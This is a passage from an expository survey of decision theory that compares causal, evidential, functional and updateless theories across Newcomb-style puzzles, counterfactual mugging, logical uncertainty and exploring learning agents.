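Both choices are stable here, unlike in Damascus, where the traveller had no stable choice. If the soldier is sure he will buy the armour, he knows he will survive with it and thinks he might have died without it. If he is sure he won't buy it, he knows he will survive without it. Rabinowicz admits that it seems strange for the rationality of an act to depend on how likely one is to perform it, but he thinks these cases are strange anyway.

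### When the counterfactual affects the decision

In 1982, Sobel defined centred chances more simply, using the ordinary chance for every act the chooser doesn't perform. Rabinowicz objected that if you decline a bet on heads and an independent coin then lands heads, the centred chance of heads given that you bet should be 1. This is the usual judgement about Morgenbesser's coin, though some philosophers reject it. The dispute didn't affect decisions made before the toss in that case, but it can affect them when someone foresees the result.

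Suppose the foreseer gives the same report, but tails pays only $40. If you are certain that you will bet tails, Sobel's definition values tails at $40. It values heads at $50, because you aren't going to bet heads and so the coin's ordinary chance of one half applies, which makes heads look better. But if you become certain that you will bet heads, heads is worth $0 and tails is worth $20, so tails looks better and neither choice is stable. On Rabinowicz's definition, heads is worth $0 and tails $40 whatever you expect to do. A causal decision theorist who denies that Lucky would have won has a reason to use something like Sobel's definition, but then has to deal with this instability.

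Rabinowicz suggests defining the centred chance as the value that the ordinary chance approaches over time, but this definition has problems too. Suppose people toss a fair coin forever and it never lands heads. After any number of tosses, the chance that it will land heads at least once is still 1, so the definition gives a centred chance of 1. The centred chance should be 0, because heads never comes up. Rabinowicz says he doesn't know how to solve this.

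Centred chances also make the actual merit of an act depend on whether someone performs it. Suppose a bet costs $1 and pays $5 if a coin lands heads, and nobody will toss the coin unless you bet. If you bet and lose, the bet's utility is −1. If you had declined, its utility would have been 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1.5. So the bet was wrong, but it would have been right if you hadn't made it. Rabinowicz finds this worrying, though he points out that the bet's *expected* utility doesn't depend on what you actually do.

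### Which step a causal decision theorist can reject

A causal decision theorist can use centred chances to deny that CDT has to weight results by their ordinary chances. Lewis instead denied that his theory had to cover foreseers. Someone could also insist on ordinary chances and bet heads, agreeing with Lewis that she should believe the foreseer but denying that this belief should affect her bet. This reply seems the least attractive, since she would be betting on heads while almost certain that the coin will land tails.

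Gallow mentions two other responses. Jack Spencer denies that certain kinds of foreknowledge are possible, so he rejects the story. Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern propose theories that depart from orthodox CDT only when the chooser has foreknowledge.

Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, though he doesn't claim this for Lewis's version. Any version of CDT needs an account of what would happen if you acted differently, and he thinks some of the supposed problems for CDT are really problems for that account.

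One of his examples resembles Price's game with boxes. Santa has wrapped two gifts, one for you and one for your sister, with a toy in one and a lump of coal in the other. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and a reliable oracle says that the gift you put it on will contain the toy. Putting the sticker on your own gift would be good news, so EDT recommends it. But Santa has already packed the gifts. If you put the sticker on yours and find the toy, then on Gallow's account the sticker would have been on the coal if you had put it on your sister's. He rejects the tempting alternative of holding the oracle's words fixed and letting the toy change places, because the oracle's words depend on where you put the sticker.

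Gallow thinks people are drawn to such choices because they confuse controlling what they believe with controlling what is true. He recommends looking at the decision from the point of view of a friend who already knows the facts you can't influence. A friend who knew that the foreseen coin would land tails would tell you to bet tails. In Price's game with boxes, a friend who knew how the coin would land would tell you to take both boxes either way.

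Price would question whether the friend's point of view is relevant. He argues that people who are deliberating can't regard their act as correlated with anything they could find out before deciding, because they could use that information to break the correlation. If your friend told you that the coin would land tails, you could take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. If people regularly did this, Satan's report that the coin lands heads for 99 percent of two-boxers would be false.

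## A lottery number that happens to match the predictor's number

In Price's game with boxes, taking one box was evidence about a coin because Satan vouched for a strange correlation between the choice and the coin. A choice can also be evidence about a random draw without any strange connection between them, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013).

Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B displays a number, 1033. You may take box B alone or both boxes. A bank pays you $1,000,000 if the number in box B is prime and nothing if it is composite. Omega puts a prime number in the box if it predicts you will take only box B, and a composite number if it predicts you will take both. Omega's predictions have been right 99.9 percent of the time.

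A separate lottery shows a randomly drawn number on a screen. It pays you $2,000,000 if the number is composite and nothing if it is prime, whatever you do with the boxes. You have played a few thousand times before, and the lottery number was always different from Omega's. Today both are 1033. Omega knew the lottery number when it made its prediction, and its predictions are just as accurate when the numbers match. You have two minutes and no calculator, and you will be killed if you try to factor the number.

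The trolley stops you from checking whether 1033 is prime. If you could check, you could make Omega's prediction wrong every time by taking both boxes when the number is prime and only one when it is composite.

| | 1033 is prime | 1033 is composite |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $2,001,000 |

### Two reasons for taking both boxes

CDT recommends both boxes for the usual reason, since taking both gets you $1,000 more in either column.

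EDT also recommends both boxes, but the $1,000 has little to do with it. If you take both, Omega probably predicted this and chose a composite number, so the lottery probably pays. Using the 99.9 percent for each act, EDT's values are

V(box B only) = 0.999 × 1,000,000 + 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 1,001,000

V(both boxes) = 0.999 × 2,001,000 + 0.001 × 1,001,000 = 2,000,000.

FDT recommends taking only box B. *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021) explains that the number in the box depends on the output of your decision procedure, but the lottery number does not. If your procedure gave a different output, you should imagine a different number in the box and the same number on the screen.

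The theories therefore differ on what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. Suppose one player takes both boxes, the shared number is composite, and she gets $2,001,000. Another takes only box B, the shared number is prime, and he gets $1,000,000.

| What stays the same when we change the act | She would have got | He would have got |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers (CDT) | $2,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
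| The match between them (EDT) | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000 |
| The lottery number only (FDT) | $3,000,000 | $1,000 |

Strictly speaking, EDT uses evidential conditionals, which are about what someone who took the other act probably got. In Morgenbesser's coin case, if we hold fixed that Lucky lost, the result of the coin toss changes with his bet. Similarly, if we hold fixed that the lottery number matches the predictor's number, the lottery's result changes with the choice of boxes.

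### How looking only at matches creates a correlation

If you roll a red die and a blue die many times, the red results won't help you predict the blue ones. But if you keep only the rolls where the dice match, a red six always comes with a blue six. This is a *selection effect*, a correlation that appears because of which cases you look at. Turning a red die over to six in the hope of getting a blue six would be a mistake.

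The match between Omega's number and the lottery's has the same effect. If we ignore Omega's rare errors, a player who always takes only box B always sees a prime from Omega, so the numbers can match only when the lottery number is prime and he has lost the lottery. A player who always takes both boxes always sees a composite number, so the numbers can match only when she has won the lottery. Over all their games, including those without a match, the two players win the lottery equally often.

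The blackmail letter about termites works similarly, because payers receive it only when they have no termites and refusers only when they do. Among people who receive a letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. But if the probability t that a house has termites doesn't depend on whether its owner would pay, payers lose an average of $1,000 × (1 − t) more than refusers across all houses. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that an EDT agent who receives the letter still pays even if she already knew that she would.

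CDT handles the selection effect correctly in both cases, but in the lottery case it doesn't account for the connection between the player's decision procedure and Omega's number.

### Whether to condition on the match

MacDermott and colleagues give formulas that show where the theories differ. In these formulas, D is the act, D̃ is the rule that produces it, "do" marks an intervention, and Obs is what the agent observes, which here includes the match.

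CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = o]

EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = o]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

CDT and EDT condition on the observation, but FDT doesn't. An FDT agent still uses what she sees, because her rule can prescribe different acts for different observations. But she evaluates the rule by its results in all the situations it might lead to, including those where the numbers differ. MacDermott and colleagues call this property *updatelessness*. They find that it explains why FDT takes one box in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and that an updateless version of CDT would do so too. The same should be true here if Omega makes its prediction by studying the player, because the player's rule then causally influences the prediction.

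FDT lacks a theory of the impossible suppositions it needs, but that isn't why it disagrees with EDT in the lottery case. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could be true. In the lottery case, this supposition favours one box if we don't condition on the match and both boxes if we do.

### Average income under each theory

Soares compares the theories by what their followers earn over many days. He assumes that Omega makes its number match the lottery's whenever it can while still predicting correctly. Let c be the probability that the lottery number is composite. We again ignore Omega's errors.

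**CDT.** The player always takes both boxes, so Omega always shows a composite number and its bank pays nothing. She gets $1,000 from box A every day and $2,000,000 from the lottery with probability c:

1,000 + 2,000,000c.

**FDT.** The player always takes only box B, so Omega always shows a prime and its bank pays $1,000,000. The lottery pays as often as before:

1,000,000 + 2,000,000c.

**EDT.** The player takes both boxes when the numbers match. When they differ, her choice is no longer good news about the lottery, so she takes only box B, as in the standard problem. If the lottery number is composite, Omega can show the same number and correctly predict that she will take both boxes, which gives her $2,001,000. If the lottery number is prime, Omega can't match it. She would take both boxes on seeing the match, and a prime would then be the wrong number to show. Omega shows a different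 prime, she takes box B, and she gets $1,000,000. Her average income is

2,001,000c + 1,000,000(1 − c) = 1,000,000 + 1,001,000c.

| Theory | When the numbers match | Average income | At c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Lottery number is composite | 1,000 + 2,000,000c | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | Lottery number is composite | 1,000,000 + 1,001,000c | $1,500,500 |
| FDT | Lottery number is prime | 1,000,000 + 2,000,000c | $2,000,000 |

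On the days she wins the lottery, the EDT player collects $2,001,000. If she had been someone who takes only box B on a match, she would have collected $3,000,000 on those days, because Omega would have shown a prime.

She would therefore be better off if she couldn't see the lottery screen. Without knowing that the numbers matched, she would take only box B every day and earn as much as the FDT player. At c = 0.5, she should be willing to pay up to $499,500 a day to avoid seeing the screen, as long as Omega takes this into account. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage of FDT that its followers never have a reason to pay to avoid information.

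A two-boxer can reply that these averages should include only days when the numbers match, as they do today. On those days, people who take both boxes get $2,001,000, while people who take one get $1,000,000. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked how taking both could then be a bad decision. Another answered that losing the lottery is bad luck, but losing Omega's million is the player's own doing. That answer explains why someone might prefer to average over all days. But someone who thinks a choice should depend on everything the chooser knows, including that today's numbers match, can accept every figure in the table and still take both boxes.

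### When Omega decides to match

Several readers objected that the story doesn't specify how often Omega matches the lottery number. One of them thought the story was inconsistent, but Omega can predict an EDT player correctly even when the lottery number is prime, by showing her a different prime. The numbers then differ, so she takes one box, as Omega predicted. Omega would be wrong if it showed her the same prime, because she would take both boxes, or if it showed her a composite, because the numbers would differ and she would take one.

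A related objection is harder to answer. Yudkowsky stipulated that Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's, but this can't be strictly true for every player. It can be true for players who always do the same thing, but if the lottery number is prime and the player would take both boxes on a match, Omega has to avoid that number. We can drop the stipulation without giving the player any influence over the lottery, which draws its number whatever Omega does.

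To see how much the matching rule matters, let m be the probability that Omega matches a composite lottery number when it faces an EDT player. Each match costs her $999,000, so her average income is

1,000,000 + 2,000,000c − 999,000cm.

Soares assumes that m = 1, the worst case for EDT. If Omega instead shows a prime whenever the lottery number is composite, then m = 0, so the EDT player never sees a match, always takes one box and earns as much as the FDT player. One commenter used this rule to dispute Soares's claim that filling in the missing details never changes the ranking. Soares conceded that some rankings could become ties, but maintained that the details don't affect what any of the three theories recommends when the numbers match.

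The formula supports a fairly strong version of his claim about income. The incomes of CDT and FDT players don't depend on how often their numbers match. EDT players earn $999,000 × cm less than FDT players and $999,000 × (1 − cm) more than CDT players. Since cm is between 0 and 1, EDT players can tie with either group but can't earn more than FDT players or less than CDT players. This holds even if Omega uses different matching rules for followers of different theories, as long as it predicts them accurately.

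The size of EDT's loss is less certain. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested a rule that fits the story better than Soares's. Suppose there are 1,000 large primes and 1,000 large composites, and the lottery picks one of these numbers at random. Given the lottery number, Omega lists every prime that would lead you to take one box and every composite that would lead you to take both, then picks from the list at random. If the player follows EDT and the lottery number is composite, the list contains the 1,000 primes and the lottery number itself, so m is 1/1,001. She sees a match about once in 2,000 games and loses an average of about $499 a game compared with FDT, rather than $499,500.

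With matches this rare, EDT's recommendation could also depend on how many more games she expects to play. A commenter suggested that taking one box today is evidence that she will also do so on later matches, and that Omega will predict this. But taking one box today loses her about a million dollars, and being a consistent one-boxer gains her only $499 a game. Even if today's choice were perfect evidence about her later ones, she would need to expect about 2,000 more games before EDT recommended one box.

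### If the numbers must always match

*The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013) describes a version in which Omega looks at the lottery number and lets you play only if that number would also be the right one to put in your box, so the two numbers match whenever the game takes place. Someone who would take both boxes therefore plays only when the lottery number is composite, and someone who would take one box plays only when it is prime.

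Suppose you get nothing, not even a lottery payment, on days when you don't play this game. Your average income is then 2,001,000c if you take both boxes and 1,000,000(1 − c) if you take one. At c = 0.5, these are $1,000,500 and $500,000. Taking both is better whenever c is above about one third, and FDT then recommends it too. Your choice still doesn't affect how often the lottery number is composite, but it affects whether you play on those days.

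The answer changes again if the lottery pays you even when Omega doesn't let you play. One-boxers then collect $2,000,000 on the days they don't play, so their average income is 1,000,000(1 − c) + 2,000,000c, or $1,500,000 at c = 0.5. Two-boxers gain nothing from this change, because the lottery number is prime on the days they don't play. One-boxing is now better unless c is above 0.999.

Whether your choice affects your lottery winnings therefore depends on the payment rules, even though the draw is always independent of your choice. In *Newcomb's Lottery Problem* (Heighn, 2022), the rules make your winnings depend on your choice. Omega and a lottery each pick a number from 1 to 1,000. This time a composite number in box B is worth $1,000,000, and Omega puts one there if it predicts that you will take only that box. The lottery pays $4,000,000 if *both* numbers are prime. The range contains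 168 primes, so someone who always takes both boxes earns an average of 1,000 + 0.168 × 4,000,000 = $673,000, less than the one-boxer's $1,000,000. If the lottery prize is $8,000,000, the two-boxer averages $1,345,000 and does better. No selection effect is involved, since a two-boxer really does win this lottery more often.

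## Omega asks about the way a coin or a calculator did not turn out

The lottery player had to decide whether to count the days when the two numbers differed, and a single coin toss can raise a similar question. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is honest and its predictions are always right. You hadn't heard of the deal before the toss, you will never meet Omega again, and paying has no other effects.

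Before the toss, a policy of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0 under both CDT and EDT, so both theories recommend refusing. They disagree in Newcomb's problem because the forecast determines what is in a box in front of the chooser. Here the forecast makes a difference only if the coin lands heads. Paying is still evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but once the coin has landed tails, that news is worth nothing.

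Payers and refusers can agree that if the coin had landed heads, a payer would have received $10,000 and a refuser would not have. They disagree about whether this should affect what someone does when it lands tails.

### Updating on the toss

Let h be your probability that the coin landed heads. Being a payer is then worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h),

which is positive whenever h is above 1/101. Before the toss, h is one half. When you learn that the coin landed tails, you update h to 0 and the value falls to −100. The payoffs and Omega's method stay the same, so this one change accounts for the two verdicts.

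Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying. Like FDT in the lottery case, UDT is "updateless", which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes as picking a policy before updating on any observation.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that to act as you would have committed yourself to act, you have to both choose a rule rather than a single act and stop conditioning on what you observed. We can check this for the mugging by using interventions, as CDT does, to calculate how much better paying is than refusing. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and Omega's prediction, while intervening on the act leaves the prediction unchanged.

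| | Condition on tails | Don't condition on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the act | −$100 | −$50 |
| Choose the rule | −$100 | $4,950 |

If you choose a rule but condition on tails, the rule's effect on the prediction comes too late to earn you anything. If you choose an act without conditioning on tails, you count the $100 at half weight because you pay it only on tails, but you get no credit for the prediction. You get the $4,950 only if you choose a rule and don't condition on tails.

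### The case for keeping the $100

The simplest argument for refusing is that you know the coin landed tails, so neither you nor anyone else will ever receive the $10,000. Nesov's stipulation that the coin is deterministic rules out one reply, that paying might benefit a version of you who saw heads in another branch of the universe. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics say that every possible result of a chancy event occurs in some branch, but with a deterministic coin, almost no branch contains such a person.

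The counterfactual mugging page on LessWrong, the online forum where Nesov posted the case, reports general agreement that you should commit to paying if you get the chance before the toss. In Nesov's example of such a commitment, you sign a contract under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega's request. Even under CDT, you should then pay the $100 after tails. But in the original case you signed no contract, and someone who refuses to pay can ask why you should act as though you had.

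Defenders of paying often answer that you should want to be the kind of person who pays. One reader of Nesov's post imagines Omega saying that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would then certainly wish you were a payer. But someone who has just seen tails has a reason to wish she were a refuser, since refusers keep their $100. To prefer the first wish, we have to judge both as if the coin had not yet been tossed, and a refuser sees no reason to do that.

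In Newcomb's problem, if you act as if you had committed to taking one box, you usually leave with a million dollars. When Omega asks you for $100 after a coin toss, if you act as if you had committed to paying, you leave with $100 less. Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls the first kind of case "all-upside", because following the best policy gives you a better result in the situation you are actually in. It calls the second kind "mixed-upside", because some of the benefit goes to versions of you who observed something else.

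The policy calculation also has uncomfortable consequences. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the *same* toss, and would have paid you $10,000 each week if the coin had landed heads. The probabilities before the toss haven't changed, so each payment is still part of a policy worth $4,950. After a year you have paid $5,200 because of one toss that you knew all along had landed tails. Several readers raised the stakes instead. One imagined Omega asking you to murder 15 people because of what you would have gained on heads. Someone who refuses these larger demands might have moral reasons, but if not, she has to explain why the argument works for $100 and not for them.

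She could give the outcome that didn't occur some weight, but less than the outcome that did. If w is the weight of a dollar on heads relative to a dollar on tails, she should pay Omega when 10,000w is more than 100, which means when w is above 0.01. If Omega offered only $101 on heads, w would have to be above 0.99. A fully updateless chooser would pay even then, for an average gain of 50 cents. This compromise fits many people's intuitions, but the story gives us no basis for choosing w.

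Another reader introduced No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who *wouldn't* have paid Omega if they had never heard of No-mega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. The policy of paying Omega is better when

4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p,

which means that p must be below about 0.33. Defenders of paying replied that No-mega isn't part of the story. Once Omega is standing in front of you, the chance that Omega exists is close to 1, while No-mega is no more likely than before.

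But this reply updates on meeting Omega while refusing to update on the toss. If you evaluate policies from a time before you knew which of the two you would meet, how much No-mega matters depends on p. If you evaluate them now, you know that the coin landed tails. Paying is best only from some points in between, such as just after you learn that Omega exists and before you learn about the coin. Nesov's calculation uses one of these points, but you were never at it, because Omega told you about the deal and the toss together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related limitation, that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation the later self might face.

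A follower of CDT might pay if she thinks Omega uses conscious simulations, as Neal's predictor does. When she hears the request, either the coin landed tails and she is real, or it landed heads and she is a simulation whose answer determines whether the real person gets $10,000. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely and wants the real person to do well, paying is worth $4,950 on average. But Omega has told her that the coin landed tails, which would be false if she were the simulation. An Omega that is honest with everyone, including simulations, therefore couldn't predict her this way.

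### Cases without Omega

One of Nesov's readers suggested a more familiar example. A company sells a hundred lottery tickets at $100 each, and exactly one wins $10,000. Ninety-eight have already lost when the company's van comes to your house. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one of the last two tickets for you. It loses, and Bob asks you for his $100 back. The ticket was worth $5,000 on average when he bought it, and several people thought you should repay him.

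Other readers pointed out differences between Bob and Omega. You and Bob will go on being neighbours, and you want him to do this sort of thing again. These reasons for paying don't apply to Omega, which you will never see again. Also, nothing in the story says that Bob would have handed over the winnings only if you were someone who would repay him for a losing ticket.

*Embedded Agency* describes a game by Scott Garrabrant that avoids these complications. Alice and Bob play it only once. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob has an incentive to state p honestly. He is in another room and can't read Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

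| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

If Alice shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. If she never shows a card, Bob has to say one half, and she loses 25 cents either way. Hiding a low card is like paying Omega on tails, because she loses 25 cents when she could have lost nothing, and the secrecy would have helped her only if the card had been high.

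The game removes the suspicion that Omega is playing a trick, since Alice is trying to keep a secret, as poker players do. Regular poker players keep secrets partly because their opponents remember earlier hands, but Alice doesn't have this reason because she has no later hands to play. Under both CDT and EDT, she should show a low card once she sees it, and a refuser can consistently give her the same advice.

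### When each outcome rewards a choice in the other

LessWrong contributors Chris Leong and cousin_it independently devised a symmetric version called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed, and asks you for $100 either way. It pays you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
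|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays gets $9,900 however the coin lands, and someone who never pays gets nothing. In the original mugging, a refuser does better than a payer on tails, but here she does worse on both heads and tails.

CDT still recommends refusing, because what you do after one result doesn't influence Omega's earlier prediction about the other, and paying costs $100 either way.

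EDT's advice depends on how closely your two choices go together. Let r be the probability that you would have made the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. Then

V(pay) = 10,000r − 100

V(refuse) = 10,000(1 − r),

and paying is better when r is above 0.505. Most people have no reason to treat heads and tails differently, so r should be close to 1. Leong's *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) says that people who update on the toss get nothing, but a commenter pointed out that EDT can get $9,900 here by noticing this correlation. Updating on heads doesn't require you to forget how you would have behaved on tails.

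Leong takes the case to show that it is a mistake to consider only what happens given how the coin actually landed. The case does show that ignoring what you would have done in another situation can leave you poorer in your actual one. But it doesn't follow that you should pay in the original mugging, which, unlike the symmetric game, requires giving something up for the sake of an outcome that didn't occur. The same commenter noted that someone could refuse to do that and still pay in the symmetric game, because paying there is better even given how the coin landed.

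Leong's *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* tries to make the lesson harder to avoid. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what you would have chosen if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you how the coin landed, explains the arrangement and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope. If the prediction says that you wouldn't have paid, Omega does $1,000,000 of damage to you. People who always pay lose $1, and people who never pay lose $1,000,000.

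One commenter refused to pay, saying that a version of him who saw the coin land the other way doesn't exist, so he didn't care about it. Another replied that the envelope does exist. The prediction inside it is a fact about the refuser's actual situation, and his refusal has just revealed what was predicted.

This seems right, but it makes the envelope much like the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, so a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes will keep the dollar for the same reason. Another commenter asked Leong why the new version should change the mind of someone who already knows that CDT does badly against Omega. It probably shouldn't. The new version is more of a challenge to people who don't explicitly follow either theory but think they can safely ignore whatever didn't happen.

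### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. You don't know the digit. Omega tells you it is 8 and asks you for $100 because it is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay on learning it was even.

Your credence that the digit was even was one half, as with a fair coin, so the expected-value calculation still gives $4,950. But the digit wasn't set by chance, and it couldn't have been odd. Leong replies that in a deterministic universe the coin couldn't have landed heads either. He thinks the cases differ because with the coin you lack information, and two consistent worlds fit everything you know. With the digit, you lack only the ability to do a long calculation, and one of the two "worlds" you are considering contains a contradiction.

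The contradiction makes it hard for Omega to predict what you would do. The next digit is 5, for example. Suppose Omega pays on odd digits. To decide whether you get the $10,000, Omega has to know what you would do if this digit were even. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies everything, so Omega could prove both "if the digit is even, you pay" and "if the digit is even, you refuse".

Nesov suggests treating a person as a program that includes a step for calculating the digit. Omega replaces the result of that step with "even", leaves the rest of the program alone and observes the output. This works if everything the person believes about the digit comes from that one step. A commenter asked what Omega should do about someone's behaviour "if 1 was even", since whether 1 is even affects too much of a person's thinking for Omega to change it in one place. The commenter concluded that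 such questions have no objective answer.

On the other hand, "what would you do if someone *told* you that the digit was even?" does have an answer, and Omega can find it by running your program with that message as input. Leong uses this method to build an arithmetic version of the symmetric game, where people who always pay get $9,900, as before. But the method depends on your believing the message, because if you would check the digit yourself and find a 5, Omega learns only how you respond to being misled.

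*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) asks what happens if the digit later becomes as obvious to you as 2 + 2 = 4. If you considered the deal while odd and even still seemed equally likely, you would want your future self to pay, despite seeing a proof that the digit is even. Your future self would then be giving up money because a basic fact of arithmetic might have been false. A commenter suggested that Omega compare the shortest proof that you pay if the digit is even with the shortest proof that you refuse if it is even, and go by the shorter one. Someone else objected that if the digit's real value had a very short proof, this rule could deny you the money for reasons unrelated to your willingness to pay.

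Demski thinks we want to be updateless enough about arithmetic to give Omega the money, but not so updateless that we no longer understand the problem. Calculating that the policy is worth $4,950 takes arithmetic, so we can't set aside everything we know about numbers. We would presumably refuse to pay if Omega asked about the first digit of pi, which we have known since school. He sees no clear line between these cases. With the coin, it is much clearer which knowledge we are supposed to set aside.

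The coin also protects you against a dishonest choice of question. If Omega knows the digits of pi, it could pick one it knows is even and collect $100 from every payer. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit. A commenter on the 2012 post gets the same protection by having Omega toss a coin to decide whether even or odd digits will cost you money. You then had a real one-half chance of winning, whatever the digit is.

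### What to write where the calculator shows "odd"

Nesov's other case combines arithmetic and chance. On a test, you have to say whether a number Q is even. Q is the value of a long formula that you can't work out, and you think it is equally likely to be even or odd. Your calculator is right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are random. You type in the formula, the calculator shows "even", and you write that down.

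Omega then asks you to consider the counterfactual in which you typed in the same formula but the calculator showed "odd". You have to decide what Omega will write on the test sheet in that counterfactual, and you want the answer to be right.

Before you use the calculator, there are four possibilities.

| Q | Calculator shows | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0.495 |
| Even | Odd | 0.005 |
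| Odd | Odd | 0.495 |
| Odd | Even | 0.005 |

**Only the error varies.** On this reading, we hold Q fixed, whatever it is, and suppose that the calculator's chancy process went differently. Your evidence about Q is the "even" that you actually saw. The first and last rows fit that evidence, so the probability that Q is even is

0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99.

In this causal counterfactual, Q is the same number, because what the calculator shows has no influence on Q, just as Lucky's bet had no influence on the coin. "Even" therefore still has a 99 percent chance of being right, and the calculator that shows "odd" is probably making a mistake.

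**Every world where the calculator shows "odd".** On this reading, we hold fixed the formula you typed and the calculator's reliability, but not what you saw or whether Q is even. The second and third rows describe the worlds where the calculator shows "odd", and the probability that Q is odd in one of them is

0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99.

Omega should therefore write "odd". This matches the evidential conditional "if the calculator showed 'odd', Q is probably odd", said by someone who hasn't seen what it showed.

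Both calculations are correct, so the answer depends on which worlds Omega is talking about. Someone who says "the same formula on the same occasion, but a different display" seems to intend the first reading. The wording could also suggest that the calculator actually made an error and that the display is different because the error didn't happen. In that case the "even" you saw was wrong, so Q must be odd.

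It doesn't matter much that Q is a mathematical fact. Suppose instead that you shake a sealed box with a coin inside, and a scanner that is right 99 percent of the time shows heads. What should Omega write where the scanner shows tails? The coin landed before you scanned it, so if we hold its result fixed, "heads" has a 99 percent chance of being right. If we instead consider every world where the scanner shows tails, "tails" has that chance. The two readings still disagree, even though no world in this version contains a contradiction.

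Nesov wanted to contrast what we learn by thinking with what we learn by looking at a display. If you had proved that Q was even, you would tell Omega to write "even" on either reading, because no possible world would contain an odd Q. Partial reasoning falls somewhere in between. Let e be your confidence that Q is even before you use the calculator. On the second reading, "even" is the better answer only if

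0.01e > 0.99(1 − e),

so e must be above 0.99. Your own reasoning therefore has to be more reliable than the calculator to outweigh an "odd" on its display.

The choice between policies and acts matters here too. Suppose that whenever the calculator shows "odd", Omega fills in the sheet with the instruction you would give on seeing "even". If you choose your instruction before typing in the formula, "odd" will be right with a total probability of 0.495 and "even" with 0.005, so the best policy is to say "odd".

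If you update on "even" first but still weight each counterfactual by its chance, the two answers tie. You are 99 percent sure that Q is even, but if it is, the calculator had only a 1 percent chance of showing "odd". You give an odd Q a probability of 1 percent, but if Q is odd, the calculator had a 99 percent chance of showing "odd". Each answer therefore gets a weight of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. It is as if you had run the calculator twice on the same formula and got "even" once and "odd" once.

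You get 99 percent for "even" only if you update on what you saw and also treat the "odd" display as given, however unlikely it was. That is a natural way to understand "what would be true if it had shown 'odd'?", but it doesn't maximise the number of correct answers you expect before you know what the calculator will show. Someone who pays Omega after tails because she evaluates policies from before the toss should, by the same standard, tell Omega to write "odd", even while she is 99 percent sure that Q is even.

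## Learning agents that try their options at random

In the cases so far, the chooser was told how the predictor worked and what it would get from each act. A learning agent may have to find this out by acting and keeping records. Its records show what usually happened when it chose each act, which can differ from what the act causes, as in the smoking lesion problem.

Suppose half of a population has the lesion. People with it smoke with probability 0.8 and get cancer with probability 0.5. For people without it, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Smoking itself is harmless.

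| | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | 42% | 18% |
| A coin decides who smokes | 30% | 30% |

When people choose for themselves, four in five smokers have the lesion. When a coin decides, half of smokers and half of non-smokers have it, so the difference in cancer rates disappears. Randomising an act disconnects it from its usual causes, as Pearl's interventions do in a causal model. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, EDT can get all the probabilities it needs from observing similar people, but CDT needs those from the second row.

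A learning agent can run this kind of trial on itself. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts many times, receives a number called a reward each time, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Most such agents sometimes pick an act at random, which researchers call *exploration*. Without exploration, an agent might never find out that an option is better than it looked at first. These random choices also work as a randomised trial, unless a predictor foresees them.

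### Playing Newcomb's problem over and over

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem in long blocks of rounds. Within a block, it takes one box with a fixed probability p. It then compares the average reward from each act in that block and adjusts p slightly to favour the act that did better. It keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99, so it never stops exploring.

The first predictor follows Aaronson's rule, filling the opaque box with probability p without foreseeing the draws.

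| p | Average for one box | Average for both boxes | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
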